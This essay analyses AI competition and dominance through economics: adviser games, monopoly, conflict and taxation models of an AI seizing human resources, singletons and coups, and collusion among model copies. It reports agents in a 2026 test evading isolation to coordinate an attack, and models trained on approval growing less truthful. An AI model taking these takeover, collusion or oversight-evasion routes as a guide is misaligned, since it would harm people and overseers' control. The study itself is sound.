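| | Everyone gets A | Honest advice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' average benefit | 6 | 10 |
| Payoff to A's adviser | 21 | 19 |
| Payoff to B's adviser | 6 | 16 |

Silence from both advisers is not an equilibrium, because B's adviser can win the doctor over with honest advice and raise its payoff from 6 to 16. No other misleading arrangement is an equilibrium either. The doctor always prescribes exactly one of the drugs, so the average of the two advisers' payoffs is the patients' benefit plus 7.5. If patients are getting less than 10, switching to honesty raises that average, so at least one adviser must gain by switching.

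If A's maker sponsors both advisers, each gets 21 from staying silent and 19 from being honest, so neither has a reason to speak up and patients still get 6. Adding 98 more advisers with the same sponsor would not change this, but if an adviser for B replaced one of the original two, patients would get the full 10.

The size of an adviser's bias matters as well as its direction. If the bonus is below 10, an adviser prefers the patient to get the right drug rather than its sponsor's drug, so even a single adviser would be honest.

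### Three guarantees

Collina and colleagues prove three results, each under a different assumption about how the user behaves. All three assume the weighted-average condition, with values measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the user does | What else must hold | Her result in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Questions every adviser, then takes the best action given what she has learned | A single aligned adviser could lead her to the best action | At most 2ε worse than with an aligned adviser |
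| Questions every adviser, always reports her honest estimates, and usually picks the action that looks best | Her information and theirs overlap, so that having one makes the other less useful | At most 2ε worse than with everyone's information, apart from losses due to estimation errors and imperfect choices |
| Tests every adviser, then uses only the best one | Nothing | At most 2ε worse than with an aligned adviser |

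The drug example shows why the last guarantee holds. The 2ε appears because the weighted average can differ from the user's benefit by ε before the switch to honesty and by another ε after it. When she consults every adviser, the proof also requires her to act the same way whichever adviser becomes honest. She will do so if an honest adviser can show her the best action, because she will then take it no matter who told her.

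The guarantee is much weaker than it looks for a user who sometimes chooses badly. If the user has two options, the formula requires more than 10²² rounds of conversation to limit the additional losses to 0.3. Real conversations may do far better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The advisers also have to respond to one another. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose goals add up exactly to hers. If each lawyer plans as though the other did not exist, her average payoff is 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone without listening to either lawyer. If she knew the truth, her average payoff would be 2.

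All three results describe a single user. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) covers many users with different goals. One of its conditions reverses the original condition by requiring each company's goals to be close to a weighted sum of the users' goals. A company that profits from something no user wants would not meet this condition.

### Testing the condition

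To see how closely a weighted average of advisers can match a user, Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini score 1,000 ethical scenarios. One prompt stood in for the user, and 100 rewordings of it stood in for the advisers. The best weighted average of the 100 had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single adviser's. For film ratings, where the average human rating stood in for the user, the error was about 71% lower. These reductions correspond to root-mean-square errors roughly 31% and 46% lower.

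This was an easy test, because the advisers were all one model with reworded instructions, and the user was too in the ethical scenarios. Advisers with more distinct characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst, gave similar results. A better test compared real people's answers to opinion surveys with the answers of nine language models. Weighted combinations of the models' answers again matched individual people's answers better than the best single model's did.

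These experiments measure average error, but the theorems require a small gap for every action and every set of facts. A weighted average could match a doctor's judgment on a thousand ordinary cases and still be far off on one expensive drug, where a sponsor would have the most to gain.

Collina and colleagues also calculated equilibria for small games with up to six advisers. Even in the worst equilibrium for the user, the user never did worse than the guarantee and usually did better. Adding a second adviser helped significantly in most cases. No language models conversed in these games. The researchers acknowledge that real companies may not reach an equilibrium in such a complicated game, and that users may draw the wrong conclusions from what they hear. They add that the theory may fit less well as AI agents start to remember and adapt, because their makers will no longer commit to a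 fixed rule.

### Competition in persuasion

Economists had already studied rival senders who choose what information to reveal. In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Gentzkow and Kamenica showed that competition can increase or reduce the information revealed. They also found a condition on the signals available to each sender under which competition reveals at least as much information as collusion, whatever the senders want. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), they let senders choose any signal, including one correlated with a rival's. A sender can then add to what others reveal but cannot remove it, and more competition tends to reveal more information.

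Gentzkow and Kamenica compare competition with collusion, while Collina and colleagues compare it with an aligned adviser, a higher standard. Two advisers sponsored by A's maker reveal as much when they compete as when they collude, but they may reveal nothing in either case. People may also fall short of the theory. In a laboratory experiment reported in Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), two competing senders revealed more than a single sender did, but not everything.

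### Competing to be chosen

So far, the advisers' payoffs have depended on what the doctor prescribes but not on whose advice she uses. Suppose each of the two advisers sponsored by A's maker also earns a small fee if she uses its advice. Just as firms undercut each other's prices in Bertrand's model, either adviser can win the fee by being slightly more accurate than the other, and the other can respond in the same way until both are honest.

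*Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) studies a related case, in which senders compete for a customer by disclosing how good their own proposals are. Each sender discloses more as the number of senders grows, and with infinitely many they disclose everything. But each added sender also brings a new goal, which is to have the customer choose it over the others.

The fee has this effect only if the doctor can measure accuracy. If she judges advice by how convincing it sounds, the fee rewards advisers for sounding convincing.

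El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when an audience sees only the message. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote competing messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In one version, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each message. The table shows how often GPT-4o found a problem before and after training.

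| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populism in elections | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. The trained models won 52% to 58% of the election and social media contests against their untrained versions. In the sales contests, Llama won 56% and Qwen barely more than half. People also chose the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

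Most of the increases are small in absolute terms, and some of the paper's headline comparisons combine results from different models. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar traits, misrepresentation still rose by an average of 18% of its original rate, and populism by 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

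El and Zou note that real users can check claims elsewhere and punish invented ones, which their simulated audience could not do. The experiment also had only two messages compete at a time, so it can't show whether more competitors would make things worse. It shows that competing for approval can make messages less truthful when the judges cannot see the facts. Collina and colleagues rule this out in their theorems by assuming that the user knows how each adviser behaves.

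### Shared errors and side payments

The weighted-average condition might hold because many companies try to match the user's goals and err in different directions. Collina and colleagues calculate how many advisers this would take if each one's errors were independent and averaged zero. With ten possible actions, ten possible sets of facts and a 95% chance of success, 415 advisers are enough to bring ε down to 0.1. With five advisers, the same formula guarantees only an ε of about 0.91, which is useless because ε is on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation weights all advisers equally, and carefully chosen weights could do better.

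Averaging does not remove errors that the advisers share. If they all learned from the same flawed medical articles and overrate one drug by 0.2, their average overrates it by 0.2, however many advisers there are. A shared commercial interest has the same effect. If every company earns more when people spend longer talking to its adviser, no weighting of the companies' goals will cancel out that incentive.

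Collusion is a different danger because it can defeat the condition even when the condition holds exactly. The pricing agents in earlier experiments could all gain from a high price without paying one another. Advisers that meet the condition exactly cannot all gain without such payments, because honesty already gives them the highest weighted average payoff, and any scheme that made them all better off would have to raise that average.

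Payments between advisers can change this. Suppose the bonus for drug B is 60 instead of 15. The condition still holds, with a weight of 4/5 on A's adviser and 1/5 on B's, and honest advice gives them 19 and 34. If both adopt the misleading rule that B's adviser would use on its own, A's adviser gets 9 and B's gets 54. B's maker can then pay A's maker 15, which leaves each 5 better off than with honest advice, while the patients' average benefit falls from 10 to 6. A merger would have the same result, because a company that owned both advisers would get 63 from misleading the doctor and 53 from telling her the truth.

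## Would a single dominant AI behave like a monopolist

When one company sponsors every adviser, the doctor may learn nothing useful, but she can still ignore them and prescribe as she did before. A dominant AI, which no rival or government can check, might not leave people that choice. The comparison with monopoly has four steps:

1. One optimizer controls something that everyone else needs.
2. Nothing disciplines it, because it has no rivals or likely entrants, and regulators can't compel or replace it.
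3. Its goal differs from other people's goals.
4. It therefore serves its own goal at their cost.

Each step is open to doubt. Perhaps no AI will ever get far enough ahead to satisfy the first. The second is doubtful because a ruler that lives off other people's work has a reason to keep them healthy and productive, even if nobody can punish it.

Against the third, an AI might share people's goals, or at least care about people a little. A comment on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* gives such slight concern as a reason a very capable AI might spare people even if trade would not protect them. A little concern helps more when the AI gives up less by acting on it. If the monopolist in the running example valued a dollar of consumer surplus at a tenth of a dollar of profit, it would lower its price only from 60 to 57.9. But an AI with the same concern would preserve anything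 worth more than ten times as much to people as to the AI, which might include their lives.

The fourth step is too strong as a claim about monopoly. In serving itself, the monopolist leaves consumers worse off than they would be under competition, but they still gain 800 from its product.

### Taking instead of trading

Buyers can refuse a monopolist's offer, so they never end up worse off than they would be without the product. Even when the firm charges each buyer the most they would pay, their surplus falls only to zero. An agent that can take what it wants without consent can leave people with less than they had before.

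Economists of conflict study this kind of agent. Hirshleifer's *The Dark Side of the Force* treats contests, including lawsuits and business sabotage as well as war, as an activity alongside production and exchange. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) surveys models in which people divide their resources between producing things and fighting over them. The simplest of these models works like Tullock's contest for a monopoly, with weapons in place of spending.

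Suppose an AI and humanity each have 100 units of resources. A unit can make either one unit of goods or one unit of arms, and all the goods are open to seizure. If the AI's arms are k times as effective, its expected share is

k × AI's arms / (k × AI's arms + people's arms).

The table shows the equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing only its own spending on arms.

| k | AI's arms | People's arms | AI gets | People get |
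|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 99 | 99 | 1 |

Without the AI, people would produce 100 and keep it all. With k at 100, they spend most of their resources on defence and end up with 9.1.

Both sides could gain from a settlement. If people gave up their arms in return for 10 units, they would get slightly more than by fighting, and the AI would get 190. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, similarly found that agents may cooperate even when one dominates the other. Peace is therefore weak evidence that people are doing well. Once disarmed, they would also have to trust the AI to keep delivering the 10 units.

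### Would comparative advantage protect people?

Some economists expect people to keep trading with AI even if it is better than humans at everything. They rely on David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which implies that two parties can both gain from trade if each specializes in what it gives up the least to produce.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, an online essay, illustrates the theory with hamburgers and cat videos. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either one. An AI needs 5 joules to make a hamburger and 20 to make a video. If the person makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers, she gets both for the 10,000 joules she would have needed to make one. The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers and gets a video it would have needed 20 joules to make.

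The trade saves the AI 10 joules. If it seized her 10,000 joules instead, it could make 500 videos. Even if a failed attempt ended the trade, the AI would profit from trying whenever its chance of success was above 1 in 1,000. The chance would have to be higher if people could punish a failed attempt, but then the threat of punishment, rather than comparative advantage, would be protecting them.

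Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has pointed out that Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory when cars arrived. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* replies that the theory never applied to horses, because Ricardo compared trading with being left alone, and horses could not choose to be left alone. According to a reader's comment there, the United States had about 20 million horses in 1912 and 4.5 million in 1959.

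People who keep their property and their freedom may still do badly from trade. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* notes that the theory does not determine how the two sides divide the gains. In the example, a video can never trade for more than four hamburgers, because the AI can make a video itself with the energy it needs to make four hamburgers. If the AI learned to make videos for 5 joules, a video would be worth at most one hamburger. The person could still make her own hamburger, but only if she owned 10,000 joules. If she had to buy the energy, she would bid against an AI that could make 2,000 hamburgers with the same 10,000 joules.

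An optimist quoted in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* accepts that AI could make energy so expensive that people could not afford food, but expects governments to prevent this by limiting or taxing its use. *AGI will not make labor worthless* predicts that people will own the AI systems and spend some of the profits on one another's work. Both predictions are reasonable if humans control the economy, but a dominant AI would have no owners who could collect its profits and no government that could tax it.

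### Taxing instead of plundering

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, may restrain itself even if it cares nothing for them and cannot be punished. He applies Mancur Olson's reasoning about autocrats, that a ruler with a lasting claim on everyone's output loses by ruining the people who produce it.

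In his model, the AI wants zinc, which people produce. It can take everything, which gives it S now and only s in each later period, because people then have less reason or ability to produce. Or it can tax them and get T every period. With δ measuring patience, as it did for colluding firms, taxing is at least as good when

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose people produce 100 units a year. The AI could take all 100 this year and 10 a year afterwards, or tax them 40 every year. It will choose the tax if its discount factor, δ, is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient enough, since it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He warns that designing AI to care only about the near future, which some researchers hope would make it safer, could make a powerful AI more inclined to plunder.

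The argument depends on T being larger than s. If the AI could run the mines itself and produce 50 units a year, seizing them would give it more than the tax both now and later, so it would gain by seizing them however patient it was. Thompson replies that the AI would have better uses for its computing power than mundane work. That may be a reason for it to leave the work to people, but the mines, land and energy would still be worth taking if machines could use them better.

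Patience can also have the opposite effect. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that winning a fight may improve a party's position for years, whereas a series of short settlements does not. A party that cares enough about the future may then choose to fight even if settling is better in the short run. A patient AI might therefore attack people to secure control and tax them afterward.

Thompson also considers an AI that deals with people only once. People could refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless the AI paid in advance. This works if they can choose how much to produce, but an AI strong enough to force them to work would not need to pay. Thompson accepts that even his patient autocrat might enslave people, though he expects it to provide food, healthcare and education where these raised output. He shows that an AI with no concern for people might have reasons not to destroy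 them, which is a much lower standard than leaving them with a gain like the 800 that consumers get from an ordinary monopoly.

### What a single agent could do better

The comparison with monopoly can also make a dominant AI look worse than it would be. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship or a democratic world republic, and it could be good, bad or neutral.

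A singleton can solve problems that independent powers create for one another. In the first row of the conflict table, two equal parties spend half their resources on arms. If a single agent controlled both, it could produce 200 instead of 100. Bostrom's examples include arms races and wasteful races to colonize space.

A single owner may also look after a shared resource better. Suppose that running a fishing boat costs 20 and that each boat on a lake catches fish worth 100 minus the number of boats. If anyone can fish, boats keep arriving until there are 80, when each catches fish worth 20 and makes no profit. A single owner would send 40 boats, each catching fish worth 60, and make a total profit of 1,600. These are the same numbers as in the running example, but here the smaller quantity is efficient, because the owner holds back boats that would reduce the others' catch, while the monopolist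 held back output to raise the price.

Rivalry between AI systems could also put people in more danger. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) suggests that one of two misaligned AIs might move against humans early to gain an advantage over the other. A single AI would not have that reason to hurry. This is a conjecture, since the paper's formal results cover only one AI facing one human authority.

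*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that the real choice is between designing AI systems from the start to deal with other agents and putting the problem off until the systems are in use, when it is hardest to manage. Some people conclude that one well-aligned system would be safer than a poorly understood population of them, but the paper rejects that comparison.

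The advantages of a singleton are worth having only if its goals are good. Bostrom recognizes that a singleton makes everyone's future depend on one decision-maker. When a state adopts a ruinous policy, its people can leave, other states may overtake it, and reformers can copy a neighbour that is doing better. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton, and surveillance might let it last forever.

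### Could one planner know enough?

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could not collect the knowledge needed to run an economy. Much of that knowledge is about particular places and moments, such as which machine is idle today. Prices let people use this knowledge without gathering it in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and factories use less tin without having to know why.

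AI weakens this objection. A system that could read every stock record and talk to millions of people at once would have much more information than a price conveys. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would be as rigid and unimaginative as a large bureaucracy, and notes that it could contain many independent agents with goals of their own. A dominant AI could therefore keep markets wherever they worked better than its own plans.

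A dominant AI would still face part of Hayek's knowledge problem. People who expect it to use their answers against them have a reason to lie, just as a buyer willing to pay 90 wants to seem willing to pay only 20. Other knowledge does not exist until somebody offers a new product and finds out whether anyone wants it.

Better knowledge also makes a selfish ruler more dangerous. The monopolist that knew what each buyer would pay left its customers none of the gains from trade. An AI that found it hard to learn what people know would have more reason to leave them free to use their knowledge themselves.

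### One AI or many

To become a singleton, an AI would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as enough superiority to dominate the world completely. The article notes that domination may be much harder than threatening destruction. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not gain control of the Soviet Union.

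How far ahead a leader gets depends on its head start and on how quickly AI can improve itself. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of five equal rivals, every system doubles in capability at the same rate, and the rivals can add their capabilities together.

| Time to double | Leader compared with one rival | Leader compared with all five together |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times as capable | weaker |
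| 3 months | 4 times as capable | weaker |
| 1 month | 64 times as capable | about 13 times as capable |

A doubling time of one month would be hard to sustain if each improvement required months of training, or new chips and power stations. If improvement also became harder as AI advanced, the rivals would start to catch up. The leader would then have to turn its capability into control before they caught up. It might manage this with a cyberattack on their computers, but winning elections or slowly accumulating money would probably take too long.

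In the middle row, the leader can defeat any single rival but not all five together, so the rivals have a strong reason to join forces. They would have to notice the threat in time and refuse separate deals with the leader. If two of them accepted the leader's promise of a share of the world, the other three could not stop it.

Even a large lead might not give an AI control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligence. It also cites other analysts who think espionage would soon erase any lead. Bostrom thought in 2005 that a singleton would more likely than not form eventually. The arithmetic suggests that a close race is unlikely to produce one unless AI improves very quickly, though it does not rule out a slower route,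 such as a merger or a treaty.

### People who dominate by means of AI

The dominant agent might also be a government, a company or a single person controlling an obedient AI. Rendall and colleagues distinguish between a state that uses superintelligence to dominate all others and a superintelligence that escapes control and becomes dominant itself. They argue that a race between the United States and China makes the second outcome more likely by encouraging both to neglect safety.

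*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a state with a decisive advantage could forcibly stop every other AI programme. Someone within that state who commanded the AI could then overthrow the government in a "snap coup", perhaps by using a backdoor that an engineer had left in the system. The paper also quotes a report in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that one person could have millions of superintelligent systems helping to seize power.

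A human dictator depends on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI that could do their work would remove this check, and the more reliably it obeyed, the fewer people the dictator would need. Research that makes AI follow instructions therefore reduces the danger from the AI itself but can increase the danger from whoever gives the instructions.

Human rulers need breathable air and a habitable planet, and most care about somebody besides themselves, so they are less likely than an indifferent AI to let everyone die. But by Thompson's reasoning, they may also be more inclined to plunder, because they expect to die and so stand to gain less from their subjects' future output.

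## Would many AI systems resemble perfect competition

The alternative to a dominant AI is a multipolar world, in which several AI systems or owners are powerful but none can override the rest. Such a world might contain millions of AI agents that buy, sell and bargain. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect that agents checking prices for their users would make good deals much easier to find, which would bring markets closer to perfect competition. Whether the agents would also be price-takers depends on how independently they decide, who controls them, and whether anyone can stop them from seizing what they would otherwise have to buy.

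### Copies that act together

Suppose 80 agents can each make one unit of the good in the running example, at a cost of 20. If they all decide separately, the price stays close to 20. Now suppose that K of them are copies of one model and choose the output that maximizes their joint profit, while the other agents sell everything they can make. If the copies sell Q units between them, the price is 20 + K − Q and their profit is

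(K − Q) × Q.

This is largest when Q = K/2, so the price is 20 + K/2.

| Copies acting together | Units they sell | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 20.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 24 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 80 | 40 | 60 |

The market has 80 sellers in every row, but in the last row they charge as much as a monopolist.

An ordinary cartel of 40 sellers would have trouble lasting, because each member earns 10 and could earn 19.5 by secretly selling its whole unit. Copies may be less tempted, because a copy that decides to sell its whole unit can expect the other 39 to decide the same, which would bring the price back to 20 and leave them all earning nothing.

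Hadfield and Koh describe a more exact version of this reasoning. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both are worse off if both betray than if neither does. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even if they play only once. For example, a program might cooperate only with an exact copy of itself.

Agents have coordinated on a large scale outside a pricing game. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on agents it meant to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and some agents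 risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

This shows that agents can overcome an attempt to keep them separate, which matters for any market that relies on their independence. It doesn't show that they would fix prices. The agents in the test shared an aim, their cooperation sometimes turned into conflict, and most of the tens of thousands of them never joined the discussion. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions, copies of one model sabotaged each other. Copies that work for different owners will often have opposed goals too.

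How readily agents cooperate may also depend on their training. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that OpenAI partly blames its practice of training agents to work under a coordinating agent, which taught them to defer to other agents. A developer could change that practice but might have a reason not to. Hadfield and Koh point out that a company might sell agents to competing firms because those agents are good at keeping prices high.

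### Small agents, large owners

An owner with many agents may have a large share of the market even if each agent's share is tiny. Every agent also needs computing power, and the markets for chips and cloud computing look more concentrated than the market for AI models, as Goldstein and Salib accept. A single supplier of computing power could charge a monopoly price however many agents competed to use it, just as a single supplier of goods could when selling through many competing shops.

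Firms that use AI might also grow larger than today's firms. Economists usually attribute the limits on a firm's size to the difficulty of managing people, who communicate slowly and may avoid work when nobody is watching. Hadfield and Koh argue that these limits may not apply to AI agents, which can exchange information almost instantly and don't have to dislike work. If one agent learns to do a job better, its owner can copy the improvement to all the others.

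In a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, a fall in the cost of running different activities together can suddenly replace many specialized firms with a few large ones that operate in many industries. Hadfield and Koh caution that large firms need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers. A large firm that sells in a hundred industries could still face many rivals in each.

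Anyone who can rent computing power can enter the market by running another agent on a model that is free to download. Entry is harder for developers of leading models, who have needed funding rounds in the tens of billions of dollars.

One capable newcomer can disrupt coordination among existing firms. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites the French mobile market, where three operators had coordinated to avoid offering cheap plans. After a fourth operator, Free Mobile, entered in 2012, each of the three launched a low-cost brand. Free Mobile gained by doing what the others had avoided. A newcomer that ran the same model as its rivals might instead settle on the same prices.

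### Who would enforce property

The first welfare theorem assumes that everyone keeps what they own until they agree to trade it, and some institution has to enforce this. Hadfield and Koh note that voluntary trade depends on laws about property, contracts and acting on another's behalf, and that these laws identify people and companies but not AI agents. If an agent breaks a contract, the other party may not know whom to sue.

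Hadfield and Koh discuss two solutions. A government could require every agent to have a registered owner who is liable for what it does. However, courts are often reluctant to hold people responsible for harm they could not foresee or prevent, and an owner who tells an agent to make a million dollars may foresee little of how it will do so. Alternatively, the law could treat agents as legal persons, as it does corporations, in which case the agents would need property of their own for courts to seize.

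Either solution requires a court to recognize the same agent later. Idowu and colleagues warn that a developer could change a punished model slightly and release it under a new name. A ban on one version would then be easy to evade.

These are problems for a government that is still stronger than the agents. If AI systems became far better at fighting than people, having many of them would not by itself protect human property. The systems might restrain one another, or they might divide people's land and energy among themselves, as Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland. They could also enforce strict property rules that cover only AI systems.

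### Whose welfare the theorem covers

If these conditions all hold and every agent is a price-taker, the outcome is Pareto efficient, but people could still be poor. If AI systems own 99 of the world's 100 units of energy and people own one, giving people a second unit would leave an AI system worse off, so it would not be a Pareto improvement.

People might not even gain from trading with the AI systems. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with a fixed stock of money, in which each agent spends a fixed share of its money on each seller, including itself. How well an agent does depends on how much it gets for each dollar and how many dollars come back to it in the long run.

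Suppose a person gets a benefit of 1 for each dollar she spends on her own products and 1.5 for each dollar she spends on an AI's, and the AI spends all its money on hers. If she buys only from herself, she eventually holds all the money and gets a benefit of 1 per dollar. If she buys only from the AI, she holds half the money on average, so her benefit falls to 0.75 per dollar of the total. The AI's products have to be at least twice as good as her own to be worth buying.

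Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AI agents and two people. Every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI than from either person. In every equilibrium, the AI agents and the people buy nothing from each other:

1. An AI that bought from a person could spend that money on its own products instead. It would get more for each dollar and keep the money, so it never buys from people.
2. A person who bought from an AI would therefore never get the money back, and would eventually have none left.

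*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) describes a similar equilibrium with two people and one AI. The people buy only from each other, although the AI offers more for their money at the time.

The result depends heavily on holding fixed what a dollar buys. In a normal market, people could lower their prices until the AI agents found their products worth buying, as Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage predicts. The separation in the model also leaves people with everything they could produce for each other. The model leaves out competition for land and energy, and people would lose that protection if the AI agents outbid them for either.

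People who own plenty may have a different problem, which is that their agents don't choose what they would have chosen. Hadfield and Koh compare instructions for an agent to a contract, which can't cover every situation. Suppose every buyer in the running example uses an agent that overvalues the good by 10. At the competitive price of 20, the agents buy 90 units instead of 80. The ten extra buyers pay 20 for something worth less than that to them, and lose 50 in total. Nobody has market power, and the outcome is efficient when judged by the agents' valuations.

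The agents' mistakes can also distort prices. If sellers had only 80 units, the same overvaluation would raise the price from 20 to 30, and people would pay 800 more for the same goods. Hadfield and Koh explain that this effect on prices disappears in a large market if the agents' mistakes are independent and average to zero. But copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes. In some markets, the mistakes could help buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which agents' distorted choices lead sellers with market power to lower their prices, and consumers gain more from the lower prices than they lose from the mistakes.

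*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) builds the gap between agents and users into the first welfare theorem. The buyer in place 85 values the good at 15, but her agent acts as if she valued it at 25, so the gap is 10. If her agent delegates the purchase to a second agent that adds another 5, the gap grows to 15. Perrier shows that the usual proof still works if the user's budget accounts for the cost of this gap, and if prices or rules also deal with other effects of AI, such as manipulation. These conditions are demanding, since the buyer would have to know how far her agent's goals differ from hers.

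Applying the theorem also requires deciding whose welfare counts. Perrier classifies AI systems as tools, delegates, self-directed agents or beings with welfare of their own, and counts only the last two alongside people. The same market outcome can be efficient under one classification and inefficient under another. In the energy example, leaving the AI systems with 99 units is efficient if their welfare counts, but inefficient if it doesn't, because giving all 99 to people would help people without hurting anyone who counts.

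### Redistribution when agents can copy themselves

A government might respond by redistributing wealth and then leaving the rest to the market, as the second welfare theorem suggests. Perrier's other *Post-AGI Economies* paper (2026), which covers this theorem, lists several reasons this approach could fail.

First, AI systems can copy themselves. Suppose a government divides 100 units equally between one person and one AI, so each gets 50. If the AI makes eight copies of itself before the government pays, there are ten recipients and the person gets 10. The transfer would no longer be a lump sum, so the government would need a rule for deciding which copies count as separate agents.

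Money also cannot replace some rights. If no payment would compensate people for losing control over their medical treatment, for instance, the government has to protect that control directly. Perrier adds that a capable AI might change what people want. Economists normally judge an outcome by people's preferences, but this test is of little use if an AI has persuaded people to prefer whatever it gives them.

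The theorem also assumes a government that can collect the transfers and check that everyone has complied. Perrier expects this to be difficult when AI systems can plan and negotiate faster than institutions respond. Redistribution would be easiest before AI systems or a small group of owners held most of the wealth.

### An economy that leaves people out

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how competition could lead to human extinction without any single system or company being responsible. In his main story, companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that hold back fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other, in mining, construction and manufacturing, until they can operate without anyone else. Critch calls this network the "production web".

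For years the companies sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so courts that judge competition by its effect on consumers find nothing wrong. Countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. By the time people realize that the companies are not serving them, they are too dependent to shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, which machines can do without.

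Critch also tells versions of the story in which companies automate engineering before management, or banks keep up with the change instead of falling behind, and they end the same way. He compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant, who will get there regardless of who is in front or who briefly wanders off. Correcting one company would do little if another took its place, so he recommends reducing the pressure to compete as well as giving AI systems better goals.

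*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to governments and culture as well as the economy. Institutions serve people partly because they need workers, consumers and citizens, and this need shrinks as AI takes over those roles. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2023 classification by Critch and Stuart Russell that includes a gradual transfer of control to AI, driven by companies' need to operate and make deals faster. They also cite Dan Hendrycks, who argues that evolutionary pressure will generally favour selfish AI systems.

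*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such accounts for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies still needed human workers, the production web could not become self-sufficient.

### Do these failures need misaligned systems?

Critics of Critch's story ask why companies whose AI systems serve their owners would destroy what those owners need to live. If food became scarce, its price would rise, and an AI that worked for people would try to produce more. They suspect that the systems in the story are misaligned from the start, in which case competition is not the main cause of the destruction.

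They also doubt that looking after people would put a company at much of a disadvantage. Suppose two AI companies start the same size, and each can grow by 10% a year if it reinvests all its income. One does so, while the other spends 1% of its income on people and grows by 9.9%. After a century, the second company is 91% as large as the first. If it spent 20%, it would be only 16% as large, so the argument depends on human needs remaining a small part of the economy.

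Human supervision may put a company at a far greater disadvantage than human consumption does. If a board takes a day to approve deals that a rival's AI completes in a minute, the company may lose all of them. The board might then tell its AI to act without asking. The AI could follow that instruction faithfully and still make choices the board dislikes, and every board might prefer that all companies slow down together. An AI rewarded for raising the share price can also harm shareholders, for example by running a factory that makes them richer but pollutes their drinking water.

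Hadfield and Koh summarize a model by Ely and Szentes in which misaligned machines are central. Machines can make goods for people or copies of themselves. A few "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster, and buyers can't reliably tell them apart from the others, so prices don't direct resources away from them. In every stable equilibrium, machines produce only more machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

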